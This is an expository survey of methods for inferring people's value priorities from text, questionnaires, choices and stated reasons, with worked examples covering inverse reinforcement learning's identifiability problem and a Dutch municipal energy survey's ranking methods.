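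Checking whether any annotator shared the classifier's answer is a lenient test, since one careless annotator can make a mistake look reasonable. The test is more useful for comparing kinds of training. When the classifier had trained on the topic being tested, no annotator shared its answer in about 20% of its errors. When it had trained only on the other six topics, the figure was 40%. Disagreement between annotators therefore explains many errors on a familiar topic, but a smaller share of those on an unfamiliar one.

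### Predicting one person's reading

A developer can try to predict the differences between readers. Dobrinoiu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, information about how each student had read a text, including the sentiment, emotions, argument and topic the student saw in it, and the student's annotations of similar texts. The model then predicted which values that student would assign to the text.

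Without this information, the average F1 was 0.217. With all four kinds of annotation and nine similar texts, it was 0.351, and the best result for any student was 0.444. A single kind of annotation generally did not help. The student who knew most about value theory had the highest scores, perhaps because that student labelled more consistently.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from knowing the reader. The experiment had no condition in which the model received a different student's annotations, so the annotations might have helped by adding information about the text, whoever wrote them. The method also requires the person to annotate the same text whose values the model has to predict, and an agent could instead ask the person which values they see in it.

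A much larger study had similar results. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) collected 32,370 annotations from 1,079 people on 5,211 social media posts. Agreement was low, both among the people and between people and language models. When the researchers modelled the differences between readers, people agreed with the resulting predictions more than they agreed with one another.

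Predicting the average reader's rating is easier. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports a test on 4,503 of the same posts, each rated by at least four annotators. The typical error in predicting the consensus was 1.45 for a language model and 1.74 for an individual annotator. A model can predict the consensus well even when annotators disagree. Suppose four people rate how strongly a post expresses a value, on a scale from 0 to 6, and answer 0, 0, 6 and 6. A program that answers 3 matches the average exactly but is off by 3 points for each person.

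### What a classifier should output

Whether a sentence has one correct label depends on what the label is for. A platform that wants to show people posts they will find valuable needs to know how each reader sees a post, while a researcher who studies public debate may want the typical reading. Value inference tries to identify what the writer cared about. When five students disagree about a resident's justification, the resident may still have had a definite reason, and the disagreement shows only that the sentence is weak evidence of it. The annotators in all these studies were readers, so even perfect agreement among them would not prove that they were right about the writer.

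For this purpose, forcing a single answer throws away useful information. Liscio suggests training classifiers on the full range of annotations instead of the majority's choice. Suppose three of five annotators say that a sentence expresses safety. The usual method records a 1 for safety, while the alternative records q = 0.6. During training, the classifier adjusts its probability p to reduce the loss

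loss = −q × ln(p) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

The training loss is lowest when the classifier's predicted probability p equals the target q. If three of five annotators chose a value, training on the majority label pushes p towards 1, as if all five had agreed. Training on the full range of labels pushes p towards 0.6, and the prediction for a second value that two of the five chose towards 0.4 rather than 0.

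A classifier may give a sentence a probability of 0.6 because readers disagree about similar sentences, or because its training data included too few of them. A developer can try to find out which by training several classifiers from different starting points. If all of them give about 0.6, disagreement between readers is the likelier cause. If some give 0.1 and others 0.9, the training data probably had too few examples on that topic, and adding a few hundred labelled ones might help.

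More examples will not help a classifier resolve an inherently ambiguous sentence. An agent talking with the writer can ask what they meant. When the sentence comes from a survey that has already closed, the agent can pass both possible values to the next step with their probabilities, so that the estimate of how the person ranks their values reflects the uncertainty.

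## Estimating priorities from questionnaires and choices

We can know which values someone mentions without knowing which they would give up for another. Psychologists usually estimate these priorities with questionnaires, and computer scientists have also tried to infer them from behaviour. Both methods can rank a person's values without any text from that person, but each has a weakness that helps explain why Liscio and his colleagues also want people's reasons.

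### Scoring a questionnaire

In Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, people read short descriptions of someone, such as a person who likes to make their own decisions, and rate how much that person is like them. The version in the European Social Survey has 21 portraits, three for universalism and two for each of the other nine values. According to the scoring instructions from GESIS, a German social science institute, ratings run from 1 ("very much like me") to 6 ("not like me at all"), and a value's score is the average rating of its portraits. A low score therefore means the value is important to the person.

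Some people say that nearly every portrait resembles them, while others say that hardly any do. To correct for this, researchers often subtract a person's average rating from each of their scores. The psychologists Borg and Bardi quote Schwartz's reason, which is that trade-offs between values influence behaviour, so researchers should measure each value's relative importance. Here is an example with two invented respondents:

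| | Amber | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the security portraits | 2 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Ratings of the self-direction portraits | 1 and 2 | 4 and 5 |
| Security score | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Self-direction score | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Average of all 21 ratings | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Corrected security score | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Corrected self-direction score | −0.5 | +0.5 |

Before the correction, security seems more important to Amber than to Ben (2.5 against 3.0). After it, security is clearly more important to Ben than to Amber, relative to each person's other values. The correction never changes the order of a person's values, because it subtracts the same number from all of them. But it also removes any real difference in how strongly two people hold their values overall, so if Ben cared less than Amber about everything, the corrected scores would not show it.

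Most scores depend on only two answers, so changing one answer by a point moves a score by half a point. An agent shouldn't give much weight to small differences between scores when ranking one person's values.

### Tested, but general

Psychologists have tested these questionnaires far more thoroughly than anyone has tested value inference from text. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, analysed answers from 53,472 people to 32 language versions of the questionnaire for the nineteen values. The questionnaire reliably measured 15 of them in the vast majority of the groups. Like a general list of values, a standard set of portraits lets researchers compare people, countries and years.

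These tests do not resolve Liscio and colleagues' objection that questionnaires are insensitive to context. Amber's answers put self-direction above security, but she was rating descriptions of imaginary people, and her answers had no consequences for her.

If an agent knows nothing else about its user, a general ranking is probably a reasonable first guess. Evidence about the decision itself should override it.

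### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning takes a person's observed actions and produces a reward function that would make those actions sensible. A reward function gives each action in each situation a number. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer specifies this function, and a program learns to behave in a way that produces a high total. The inverse method starts with a candidate function, calculates how someone pursuing a high total would behave, compares this with the person's actual behaviour, and adjusts the function until the two match.

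Take the person who installs solar panels. Suppose the panels save 300 euros a year and avoid one tonne of carbon dioxide, and that the person's reward for any option is

R = euros saved + c × tonnes avoided

where c is the number of euros they would give up to avoid a tonne. If c is 0, they care only about savings. If it is very large, they care almost entirely about the climate, and in between they care about both. Installing the panels gives a reward of 300 + c, which is positive in every case, so this choice reveals nothing about c.

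Other choices can narrow the range for c. If the same person accepts a green electricity tariff that costs 100 euros more and avoids a tonne, c must be above 100. If they refuse a similar tariff that costs 200 euros more, c must be below 200.

This reasoning assumes that the person always picks the best option. Many programs assume instead that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but sometimes make mistakes. The probability of accepting the first tariff is then

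P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(c − 100)))

where a larger β means fewer mistakes. With β at 0.02, someone whose c is 150 accepts 73% of the time, and someone whose c is 50 accepts 27% of the time.

Systematic mistakes do not average out over many choices as random ones do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that people depart from rationality in regular ways, which biases the estimates of a program that assumes only noise. For example, a customer who never reads bills might accept every green tariff, whatever it costs, and more observations would strengthen the program's conclusion that this customer cares enormously about the climate.

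In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a variant called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the problem as a game between a person and a machine. Both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is, so they have a reason to cooperate, with the person teaching and the machine learning.

### The same behaviour, many sets of values

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the difficulty goes deeper than a shortage of data. To explain behaviour, a program has to infer what the person wants, which is the reward function R, and how they turn wants into actions, which the researchers call the planner p. The planner includes all of the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. Together the two produce the person's policy, meaning what they would do in every possible situation:

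policy = p(R)

A program can observe the policy, but not p or R separately. The table gives five explanations for the behavior of someone who installs solar panels and then pays 100 euros extra for the green tariff.

| How the person chooses | What the person wants |
|---|---|
| Picks the best option | Lower emissions, and perhaps savings too |
| Picks what looks best, but wrongly thinks the green tariff is cheaper | Savings only |
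| Always picks the worst option for their own aims | Higher emissions and higher bills |
| Picks whatever is most rewarding at once | To do exactly what they in fact do |
| Acts the same way whatever they want | Nothing |

The third explanation reverses both parts of the first. A person who maximises R and a person who minimises −R behave identically, although they want opposite things.

More observations help, as the tariffs did, if the program can assume that the person always picks the best option, but not otherwise. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the program already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, any reward function can be paired with a planner, a way of choosing actions based on that function, that produces the person's actual behaviour. For example, someone who wants only savings could behave exactly like an environmentalist, given the right pattern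 of mistakes.

### Why simplicity does not help

Most of these explanations seem absurd, and scientists often reject absurd explanations because they are needlessly complicated. This principle is known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Their argument then has three steps:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit the behaviour can recover the policy by applying one to the other. This takes only a short extra instruction, so no fitting explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy.
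2. The last two explanations in the table need little more than that description. One adds an instruction such as "give a point for whatever this person does", and the other says that the person does it regardless. They are therefore among the simplest explanations there are.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds only two minus signs. The explanation that the person minimises −R is thus about as simple as the explanation that they maximise R.

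So simplicity gives a program no basis for choosing R over −R. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that a program selecting for simplicity would probably rank an explanation in which the person wants nothing above the true one. The true explanation has to describe human biases in detail, such as the influence of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay for goods, which seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their results also require a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the true explanation is a single symbol, although they would need to know that explanation already to design the language.

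Despite this result, people work out what others want all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because observation alone cannot supply them.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

Fairly weak assumptions rule out the strangest explanations for the solar panels. If we assume that people get what they want more often than they would by choosing at random, then the person isn't trying to raise emissions and failing every time. Assuming that people care about outcomes such as money and pollution, rather than about performing one exact series of actions, rules out the explanation that the person simply wants to do whatever they do.

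The environmentalist and the mistaken saver are harder to tell apart, because both are ordinary people. To distinguish them, the program needs an assumption about which mistakes are likely. This kind of case matters most for ranking values, because a program that confuses the two will put sustainability and economic efficiency in the wrong order.

Researchers have tried several assumptions of this kind. Some researchers build particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, into their model of how a person plans, and infer the strength of those biases together with the person's preferences. Another approach starts with a model of a noisily rational planner and uses a program to adapt it to the observed behaviour. Each approach rules out some explanations of the behaviour, but can infer the wrong preferences if the person has a bias the researchers did not foresee.

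Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking at how a person reaches a decision. They imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely combination of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting confidently, and she stays in. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that she will probably lose. The two motives are exact opposites in this hand, yet either would make her choice rational. If we could see whether she was calculating odds or studying Bob, we would know which motive she had. We might be able to check this in a computer program, provided that its variables mean what their names suggest, but in a human brain we would first have to work out what the activity represents.

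The proof still applies if we ask her, because her answer is also behaviour, and she could be lying or mistaken about herself. Treating a stated reason as honest evidence is therefore another normative assumption, though a more natural one than assuming that people never make systematic mistakes.

### Separating what a value means from its weight

Standard inverse reinforcement learning produces a single reward function, which may have no clear connection to named values. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) divides the reward function into two parts. The first, called the grounding, measures how well each option serves each value and is meant to be the same for everyone. The second is a set of weights showing how much each value matters to one person.

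They illustrate this with two driving routes. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If a driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the totals are

city: 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6

highway: 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4

The driver takes the highway even though it is worse for the value they weight more heavily, because its advantage in sustainability is large enough to compensate. A strict ranking of the two values would predict the opposite choice.

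The weights can be interpreted only together with the scales. If the researchers had measured fuel in units twice as large, the sustainability scores would be −1.0 and −0.6, and the same weights would favour the city route. The claim that "efficiency matters twice as much" therefore depends on the chosen units as well as on the driver.

A program learns the grounding from pairs of action sequences, each labelled with how much better one sequence serves a given value than the other. It then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights that best reproduce a person's behaviour. The method makes three substantial assumptions: everyone understands the values the same way, a person's priorities are fixed weights, and people choose rationally according to those weights. The last is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

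### Tests on simulated agents

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two simulations. In one, firefighters in a burning high-rise balance professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving as many lives as possible, even at great risk). The program learned the meanings of both values from 10,000 comparisons, then estimated almost perfectly how six kinds of firefighter weighted them. For a firefighter with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, it estimated 0.201 and 0.800.

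The other simulation used part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments and drivers who cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program reproduced the drivers' routes but not always their weights:

| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights of one driver | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Estimated weights | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

Fast roads also tend to save fuel, so a driver who cares about efficiency often takes the same route as one who cares about sustainability. The estimate ranked this driver's values in the right order but put efficiency barely ahead of comfort, although its true weight was twice that of comfort. With these estimated weights, the program correctly predicted 95% of the driver's preferences between randomly chosen routes, its lowest score in this simulation. An agent can predict someone's choices well and still be wrong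 about how much each value matters to them.

The test conditions favoured the method. The simulated agents chose according to fixed weights, as the method assumes, and the program used their exact policies instead of a limited sample of their behaviour. The results show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how well it would work with people who forget, misjudge prices or don't read their bills.

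### Tests on train travellers

An earlier paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025), analysed a Swiss survey in which 388 people each chose between two train routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. They defined a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28% of cases where one route was better on only one of these, the program could rank either route as more comfortable.

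Their program learned shared meanings for the values and sorted the travellers into groups with different weights. With three groups, it reproduced 84.5% of an average traveller's choices.

| Main value | Weight of that value | Travellers | Choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 0.92 | 262 | 86.5% |
| Time efficiency | 0.70 | 88 | 79.7% |
| Cost efficiency | 0.89 | 38 | 81.6% |

The groups also differed in plausible ways by trip purpose, which the program had not used for sorting. Business travellers made up 23% of the group that cared most about time, compared with 9% of all travellers, and people on shopping trips were about twice as common in the cost group as overall. This suggests that the groups reflect real differences between people, but it could also mean that the weights depend on the purpose of the trip, and that the same person would belong to a different group on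 another kind of trip.

Explaining choices through named values made the model less accurate. With a single group, it reproduced 80.7% of choices, while a similar network that ignored values reproduced about 96%. But that network's internal scores matched the researchers' definitions of the three values no better than chance, so nobody could use them to tell a traveller which values their choices reflected. Both percentages measure fit to the recorded choices, which favours the less restricted network. Still, the gap suggests that three simple values with fixed weights leave out part of what people wanted.

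The study also shows how hard it is to separate what a value means from how much weight a person gives it. We can know which of two routes is better for a value without knowing by how much. Suppose route A scores 1 for speed and 0 for price, route B scores 0 for speed and 1 for price, and a traveller prefers A to B and B to a third route, C. If C scores 0.3 on both values, weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for price explain these preferences. If C scores 0.3 for speed and 0.7 for price, no weights can explain them, because C's total always lies between those of A and B. Yet both sets of scores rank the three routes in the same order on each value.

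The researchers therefore learned meanings and weights together, which reproduced more choices than learning the meanings first (80.7% against 75.0%). But this lets people's choices influence the meaning assigned to a value. For one group of travellers, the program gave comfort a weight of 0.99. The researchers suspect that it exploited the cases where they had left comfort undefined. If so, "comfort" partly meant whatever the travellers chose, much like explaining the solar panel owner's actions by saying that they want to do whatever they do.

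Even the real data came from hypothetical choices, since the travellers only said which route they preferred. Each traveller gave only nine answers, so each was assigned the weights of a group rather than an individual ranking. The group that put cost first had below-average income and less access to a car. Some of its members may value comfort as much as anyone else but be unable to pay for it.

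## Estimating priorities from choices and stated reasons

A program that sees only which train a traveller chose can't tell whether they wanted more comfort but couldn't afford it, though the traveller could say so. The energy survey in Súdwest-Fryslân asked people for their reasons as well as their choices. Each participant divided 100 points among six policy options, and Liscio and colleagues used these points and the 3,229 justifications to compare five ways of ranking an individual's values.

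### The options and the values

Four annotators had already labelled the justifications, using a list of 18 values they had drawn up from the texts themselves. Liscio and colleagues kept the values with at least 250 labels. They also dropped "necessity", which had enough labels but which they did not consider a well-formulated value. Five remained:

- cost-effectiveness: spending money well and avoiding waste
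- nature and landscape: protecting the environment and the Frisian landscape
- leadership: having someone take charge of the energy system
- cooperation: working together on a goal
- self-determination: letting residents make and carry out their own decisions about renewable energy

These five account for 2,098 of the 4,433 labels. A participant who cared mainly about sharing costs and benefits fairly, a value with 185 labels, would still get a ranking of the five, which would leave out what mattered most to them. The researchers present the short list as a simplified demonstration and say that their methods also work with longer ones.

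The table shows how many labels each value received in the justifications for each option. The published average points add up to about 93 rather than 100.

| Option | Average points | Cost | Nature | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The municipality takes the lead | 29.05 | 90 | 50 | 349 | 80 | 35 |
| 2. Residents do it themselves | 21.72 | 85 | 29 | 40 | 131 | 305 |
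| 3. The market decides | 9.39 | 102 | 11 | 42 | 35 | 7 |
| 4. Large-scale generation in a few places | 15.01 | 85 | 269 | 13 | 17 | 8 |
| 5. Storing energy for the Netherlands | 12.96 | 89 | 27 | 11 | 13 | 20 |
| 6. Becoming a major energy supplier | 4.71 | 58 | 47 | 3 | 31 | 16 |

About three-quarters of the leadership labels come from option 1, and a similar share of the self-determination labels come from option 2. The wording of each option nearly names its value. Someone who supports option 1 because "the municipality should take the lead" gets a leadership label, but their reason adds little to what we already know from their choice.

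### What a stated reason can show

The methods rest on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's claim that valuing is "deliberatively consequential", meaning that people who value something treat considerations about it as reasons when they decide what to do. *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Alice, who values online privacy. When she and her friends discuss careless sharing on social media, we would expect her to mention privacy. She might still post a photo of her own conference talk because she cares more about recognition there. But if privacy never counted in her decisions, she probably wouldn't value it.

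Liscio and colleagues reason that if a value influenced how someone divided their points, their justification should mention it. So when someone's justification for an option cites one value and omits another, the researchers treat the cited value as more important to that person for that option.

This goes further than Scheffler's claim, which is about whether a person values something, not how they rank it against other things. Alice can talk about privacy often and still put recognition first. People also leave out reasons that seem too obvious to write down. A resident might not mention cost because nobody wants to waste money, even if a higher price would have changed their vote.

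A more basic objection is that the reasons may be rationalisations, which people thought of afterwards to defend choices they had already made. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people make moral choices by intuition, not by reasoning. The survey left room for rationalisation, since people divided their points before explaining them. Liscio and colleagues respond that they treat valuing as a deliberative process because they want to support public participation and make it more legitimate, not to model how individuals make moral decisions.

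That is a reasonable answer for a municipality, which can take seriously the reasons residents are willing to give in public, even if other reasons motivated their choices. It is less helpful for a personal assistant. If Amber says she chooses based on sustainability but consistently picks the cheapest option, an assistant that acts on her explanation will keep booking things she doesn't want.

Asking for reasons may also change the priorities an agent is trying to measure. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) cites earlier research in which people reported different value priorities after someone asked them to reflect on their values. A justification could therefore honestly reflect what the person thinks now but be a poor guide to why they divided their points as they did.

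### Ranking values from choices alone

To infer values from points, the researchers needed to know which values were relevant to each option. They recorded this in a value-option matrix, with a 1 if at least 20 justifications for the option carried the value's label and a 0 otherwise. Everyone started with the same matrix, which some of the methods then adjusted for each person.

The choices-only method gives each value the total points of the options it is relevant to:

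U = VO × C

Here C is the list of points a person gave the options, VO is the matrix, and U is the resulting list of scores. In the paper's example, someone gives the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Option 5 | Option 6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 20 | |
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
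| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

Cooperation, for example, scores 10 + 20 + 30 + 20 = 80. The ranking is cost-effectiveness, cooperation, nature, leadership and self-determination.

Cost-effectiveness would have come first however this person had divided their points, because it has a 1 for every option and so always scores 100, the maximum. Liscio and colleagues point this out. Since cost-effectiveness ranks first for every resident, its rank doesn't show how much any particular resident cares about cost.

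Options 1 and 2 cause a related problem. Both have a 1 for all five values, so points given to them raise every score equally and don't affect the ranking. On average, participants gave these two options more than half of their points. A resident who gives every point to "residents do it themselves" gets the same score for all five values, so self-determination ranks no higher than leadership.

The matrix has this effect because it discards the counts. Nature gets a 1 for option 4, where annotators found it 269 times, and also for option 5, where they found it 27 times. One alternative is to use each value's share of the labels for an option. Someone who gave all their points to option 1 would then score 58 for leadership and 15 for cost-effectiveness. The researchers suggest looking for something better than a table of ones and zeros, but they don't test a graded one. Liscio and colleagues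 have published their code, so others could test one.

*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the choices of language models. It uses 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions and the values associated with each. In one, a woman must decide whether to disclose her health status. A model that chooses disclosure counts as preferring honesty, courage, empathy and three other values to privacy, independence and self. The choice doesn't show which of the six values mattered.

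"Choices only" is a slightly misleading name for the energy method, because the researchers used participants' justifications to build the matrix. The method's advantage is that it can rank the values of the many participants who wrote nothing.

### Bringing in the justifications

At the other extreme, the justifications-only method counts how often a person's justifications mention each value and ignores the points. Suppose the person in the example cites only leadership for option 3 and only nature for option 4, and gives no other justifications. Leadership and nature tie for first with one mention each, and the other three values tie for last with none.

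This method gives every reason the same weight, regardless of how many points the person gave the option it supports. Someone who cites leadership for an option with 80 points, and cost-effectiveness for two options with 10 points each, would appear to care most about cost-effectiveness.

The three remaining methods combine choices and justifications. The simplest, tie-breaking, ranks values by choices alone, then uses justifications only to order values with the same score. For example, if a person gives the options 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0 points, leadership and cooperation both score 80. If one of the person's justifications mentions cooperation and none mentions leadership, the method ranks cooperation higher.

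The method MC ("motivations over choices") can override the points. When a person cites one value for an option but the choices-only ranking puts another value higher, MC assumes that the matrix is wrong for this person and changes the higher-ranked value's entry for that option from 1 to 0.

In the worked example, the person cites leadership for option 3. Cost-effectiveness, cooperation and nature all rank above leadership, so MC removes the entries for cost-effectiveness and cooperation under option 3. Nature already had a 0 there. The person also cites nature for option 4, so MC removes the entry for cost-effectiveness under that option as well. Multiplying the new matrix by the same points gives:

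| Value | Score from choices only | Score after MC |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 50 |
| Nature and landscape | 70 | 70 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 50 |
| Self-determination | 30 | 30 |

Nature now comes first and leadership second, while cost-effectiveness falls from first place to joint third. Two short justifications have removed its automatic lead.

The scores for nature and leadership did not rise, because MC only changes ones to zeros. Suppose someone says they voted for option 5 because cooperation is needed, but cooperation has a 0 for that option. MC removes the entry for cost-effectiveness but doesn't add one for cooperation, so the person's points for option 5 still don't count toward cooperation.

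MC also treats every conflict between choices and reasons as a mistake in the matrix. Liscio and colleagues recognise that a conflict can have other causes. A classifier may have misread the justification, or the person may sincerely hold a value without acting on it. In the second case, MC will rank the value the person talks about above the one they act on.

According to the published text, MC should demote a value only if none of the person's justifications mention it, but the printed algorithm leaves out this check. If someone cites both leadership and cost-effectiveness for the same option, the algorithm removes cost-effectiveness from that option only because it had ranked higher. The two versions give the same result in the worked example, but different results for some people.

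The last method, MO, compares a person's justifications for different options. Suppose someone gives 60 points to option 1 because of leadership and 40 to option 2 because of self-determination, and the matrix marks both values as relevant to both options. Based on these justifications, MO treats leadership as the only value that counted for option 1 and self-determination as the only one for option 2, so it removes the other two entries. Leadership then scores 60 and self-determination 40, which seems sensible.

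But the other three values still score 100, although the person never mentioned them. MO removes entries only from values that the person cites somewhere, so the values people care enough to write about can rank lowest.

Running MC after MO corrects this. Because the person cited leadership for option 1 while three uncited values rank above it, MC removes those three from option 1. It does the same for option 2. Here the reasons identify which values matter and the points measure how much, so the final scores are 60 for leadership, 40 for self-determination and 0 for the rest. Justifications alone would have left leadership and self-determination tied, and choices alone would have left all five values tied.

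Liscio and colleagues therefore also tested a combined method, which runs MO, then MC, then tie-breaking. For the person who cited leadership once and cost-effectiveness twice, it ranks leadership first because 80 points support it. In the worked example, it gives the same ranking as MC because MO changes nothing and the person mentioned neither of the values still tied. On average across all participants, it reduces the number of ones in a person's matrix from 21 to 15.7.

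Every method must rank all five values. Two values can tie, but no method can leave a pair unranked for lack of evidence. The researchers accept that some values may be incomparable, but use complete rankings as a first step because incomplete ones are hard to combine fairly across a population. The drawback is that a tie can mean either that the person cares equally about two values or that they mentioned neither.

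### Measuring the distance between rankings

The researchers use the Kemeny distance to measure how much two rankings differ. For each pair of values j and k, let a be 1 if ranking A puts j above k, −1 if it puts j below k, and 0 if they tie, and let b be the same for ranking B. The distance is

d(A, B) = ½ × (sum of |a − b| over all ordered pairs j, k)

The sum counts every pair twice, as (j, k) and as (k, j), and the factor of one half corrects for this. A pair therefore adds 2 if the rankings order it oppositely, 1 if it is tied in only one of them, and 0 if they agree. Five values make ten pairs, so two opposite strict rankings are 20 apart.

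In the worked example, the rankings from choices alone and justifications alone are 12 apart:

| How the two rankings compare | Pairs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite order | Cost–nature, cost–leadership, cooperation–nature, cooperation–leadership | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Tied in the justifications only | Cost–cooperation, cost–self-determination, cooperation–self-determination, nature–leadership | 4 × 1 = 4 |
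| Same order | Nature–self-determination, leadership–self-determination | 0 |

The MC ranking lies between them, at a distance of 9 from the choices-only ranking and 3 from the justifications-only ranking. MC starts from the points, but two justifications were enough to bring it much closer to what the person wrote.

For the survey participants, the rankings from the two sources were 8.0 apart on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Some of this distance comes from missing evidence rather than from conflict between what people chose and what they said. The 876 people who wrote justifications received an average of only 2.4 labels each for the five values, so their justifications-only rankings contain many ties. A person whose justifications mention none of the five values has a five-way tie, which is 10 away from any strict ranking. Someone who mentions a single value is at least 6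 away from any strict ranking, even one that puts that value first. The researchers used this distance to decide which participants an agent should question, which tended to select people who had written little.

### Comparing the methods with human judgement

To find out which method worked best, Liscio and colleagues asked two evaluators to read participants' choices and justifications. Both evaluators knew about values and this survey, but the researchers did not tell them how the methods worked. For each participant, the evaluators compared up to four pairs of values and decided whether the person preferred one value, cared equally about both, or had given too little information to tell.

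The evaluators were knowledgeable and had both the points and the reasons, but in 281 of their 1,047 judgements they said they didn't know which of two values a resident put first. That left 766 judgements.

Both evaluators gave a usable answer to the same question in 269 cases, and they agreed in 122 of these. Kappa was 0.247, which researchers conventionally call fair agreement. Liscio and colleagues based their main comparison on the 122 matching answers to reduce the effect of either evaluator's personal bias. The table gives the percentages from Liscio's dissertation and the corresponding number of answers.

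| Method | Shared answers matched | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | 87 of 122 | 71.3% |
| Justifications only | 84 of 122 | 68.9% |
| MC | 73 of 122 | 59.8% |
| Tie-breaking | 54 of 122 | 44.3% |
| Choices only | 33 of 122 | 27.0% |
| MO | 27 of 122 | 22.1% |

The combined method matched the evaluators 2.64 times as often as choices alone. But it matched only three more answers than justifications alone, and the researchers had picked the order of its steps because it gave better results than the alternative they tried. When compared with each evaluator separately, the combined method scored 63% against 60% for justifications alone with one evaluator, and 50.9% against 50.5% with the other. This is good evidence that justifications help to reproduce a reader's judgement, but very little evidence that choices add anything once justifications are available.

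The evaluation favoured methods that used the justifications, because the evaluators also judged each participant's values partly from what that person had written. If participants were rationalising, their texts would have misled both the evaluators and the method, and the scores would look the same. Nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right, though Liscio and colleagues say that consulting them would be the most effective improvement. Another possible test would be to compare how well the methods predict the same people's choices in a later survey on energy.

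The scores for choices alone depend heavily on the matrix. Whenever the evaluators put another value above cost-effectiveness, the choices-only method was bound to be wrong. Ties also hurt it. Tie-breaking, which changes only the pairs that the points left tied, matched 21 more answers, more than a third of the gap between choices alone and the combined method. A human reader who sees 80 points for "the municipality takes the lead" can guess that leadership matters to this person without reading an explanation, but the matrix gives all five values the same credit for that option. The experiment therefore shows that this way of interpreting choices is poor, and a better matrix might have narrowed the gap.

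Comparison with the earlier study also suggests that the exact ratio is not very stable. Siebert and colleagues used the same 1,047 judgements in 2022 and reported that the combined method did 3.31 times as well as choices alone. Their printed matrix has a 1 for cooperation under option 4, although annotators had used that label only 17 times, fewer than the required 20. The later matrix corrects this to 0, which may explain some of the drop in the ratio to 2.64.

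These percentages also don't measure how often each method is right in general. The researchers drew the pairs from rankings on which the methods disagreed, since pairs on which they all agreed could not show which was best. All the methods, including the one that scored 27% using choices alone, might do better on ordinary pairs.

MO did slightly worse than choices alone, probably because it lowers the scores of values that people mention and leaves the others unchanged. It is still useful when applied before MC, as the example with 60 and 40 points shows.

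On average, leadership ranked last when values were estimated from choices alone, roughly level with self-determination, but first when they were estimated from justifications alone. A council that relied on the choices might therefore conclude that residents didn't much care who took charge, while one that relied on the justifications might make leadership the priority. The combined method ranked cost-effectiveness and nature highest, with no significant difference between them, and the other three values below.

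### When a classifier reads the justifications

The comparison with the evaluators used labels from human annotators. An agent would have to label the justifications itself, so Liscio and colleagues also trained RobBERT, an encoder for Dutch text, to recognise the five values. On justifications not used in training, its F1 score was 0.64 with the labels for all the values pooled (micro-F1) and 0.63 when averaged across the values (macro-F1). If its pooled precision and recall were equal, 36% of the labels it assigned would be wrong and it would miss 36% of the correct ones.

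This is about twice the macro-F1 that encoders reached on Schwartz's nineteen values in news and manifestos. The task was easier because there were only five values, all of them common, and people had written the texts to explain a choice. Translating the justifications into English and using English models made almost no difference.

A single missed label can change a ranking considerably. Suppose the classifier finds leadership in the example person's justification for option 3 but misses nature in the one for option 4. MC no longer removes the entry for cost-effectiveness under option 4, so cost-effectiveness scores 70 instead of 50 and moves from joint third to joint first. The new ranking is a distance of 4 from the one based on the correct labels.

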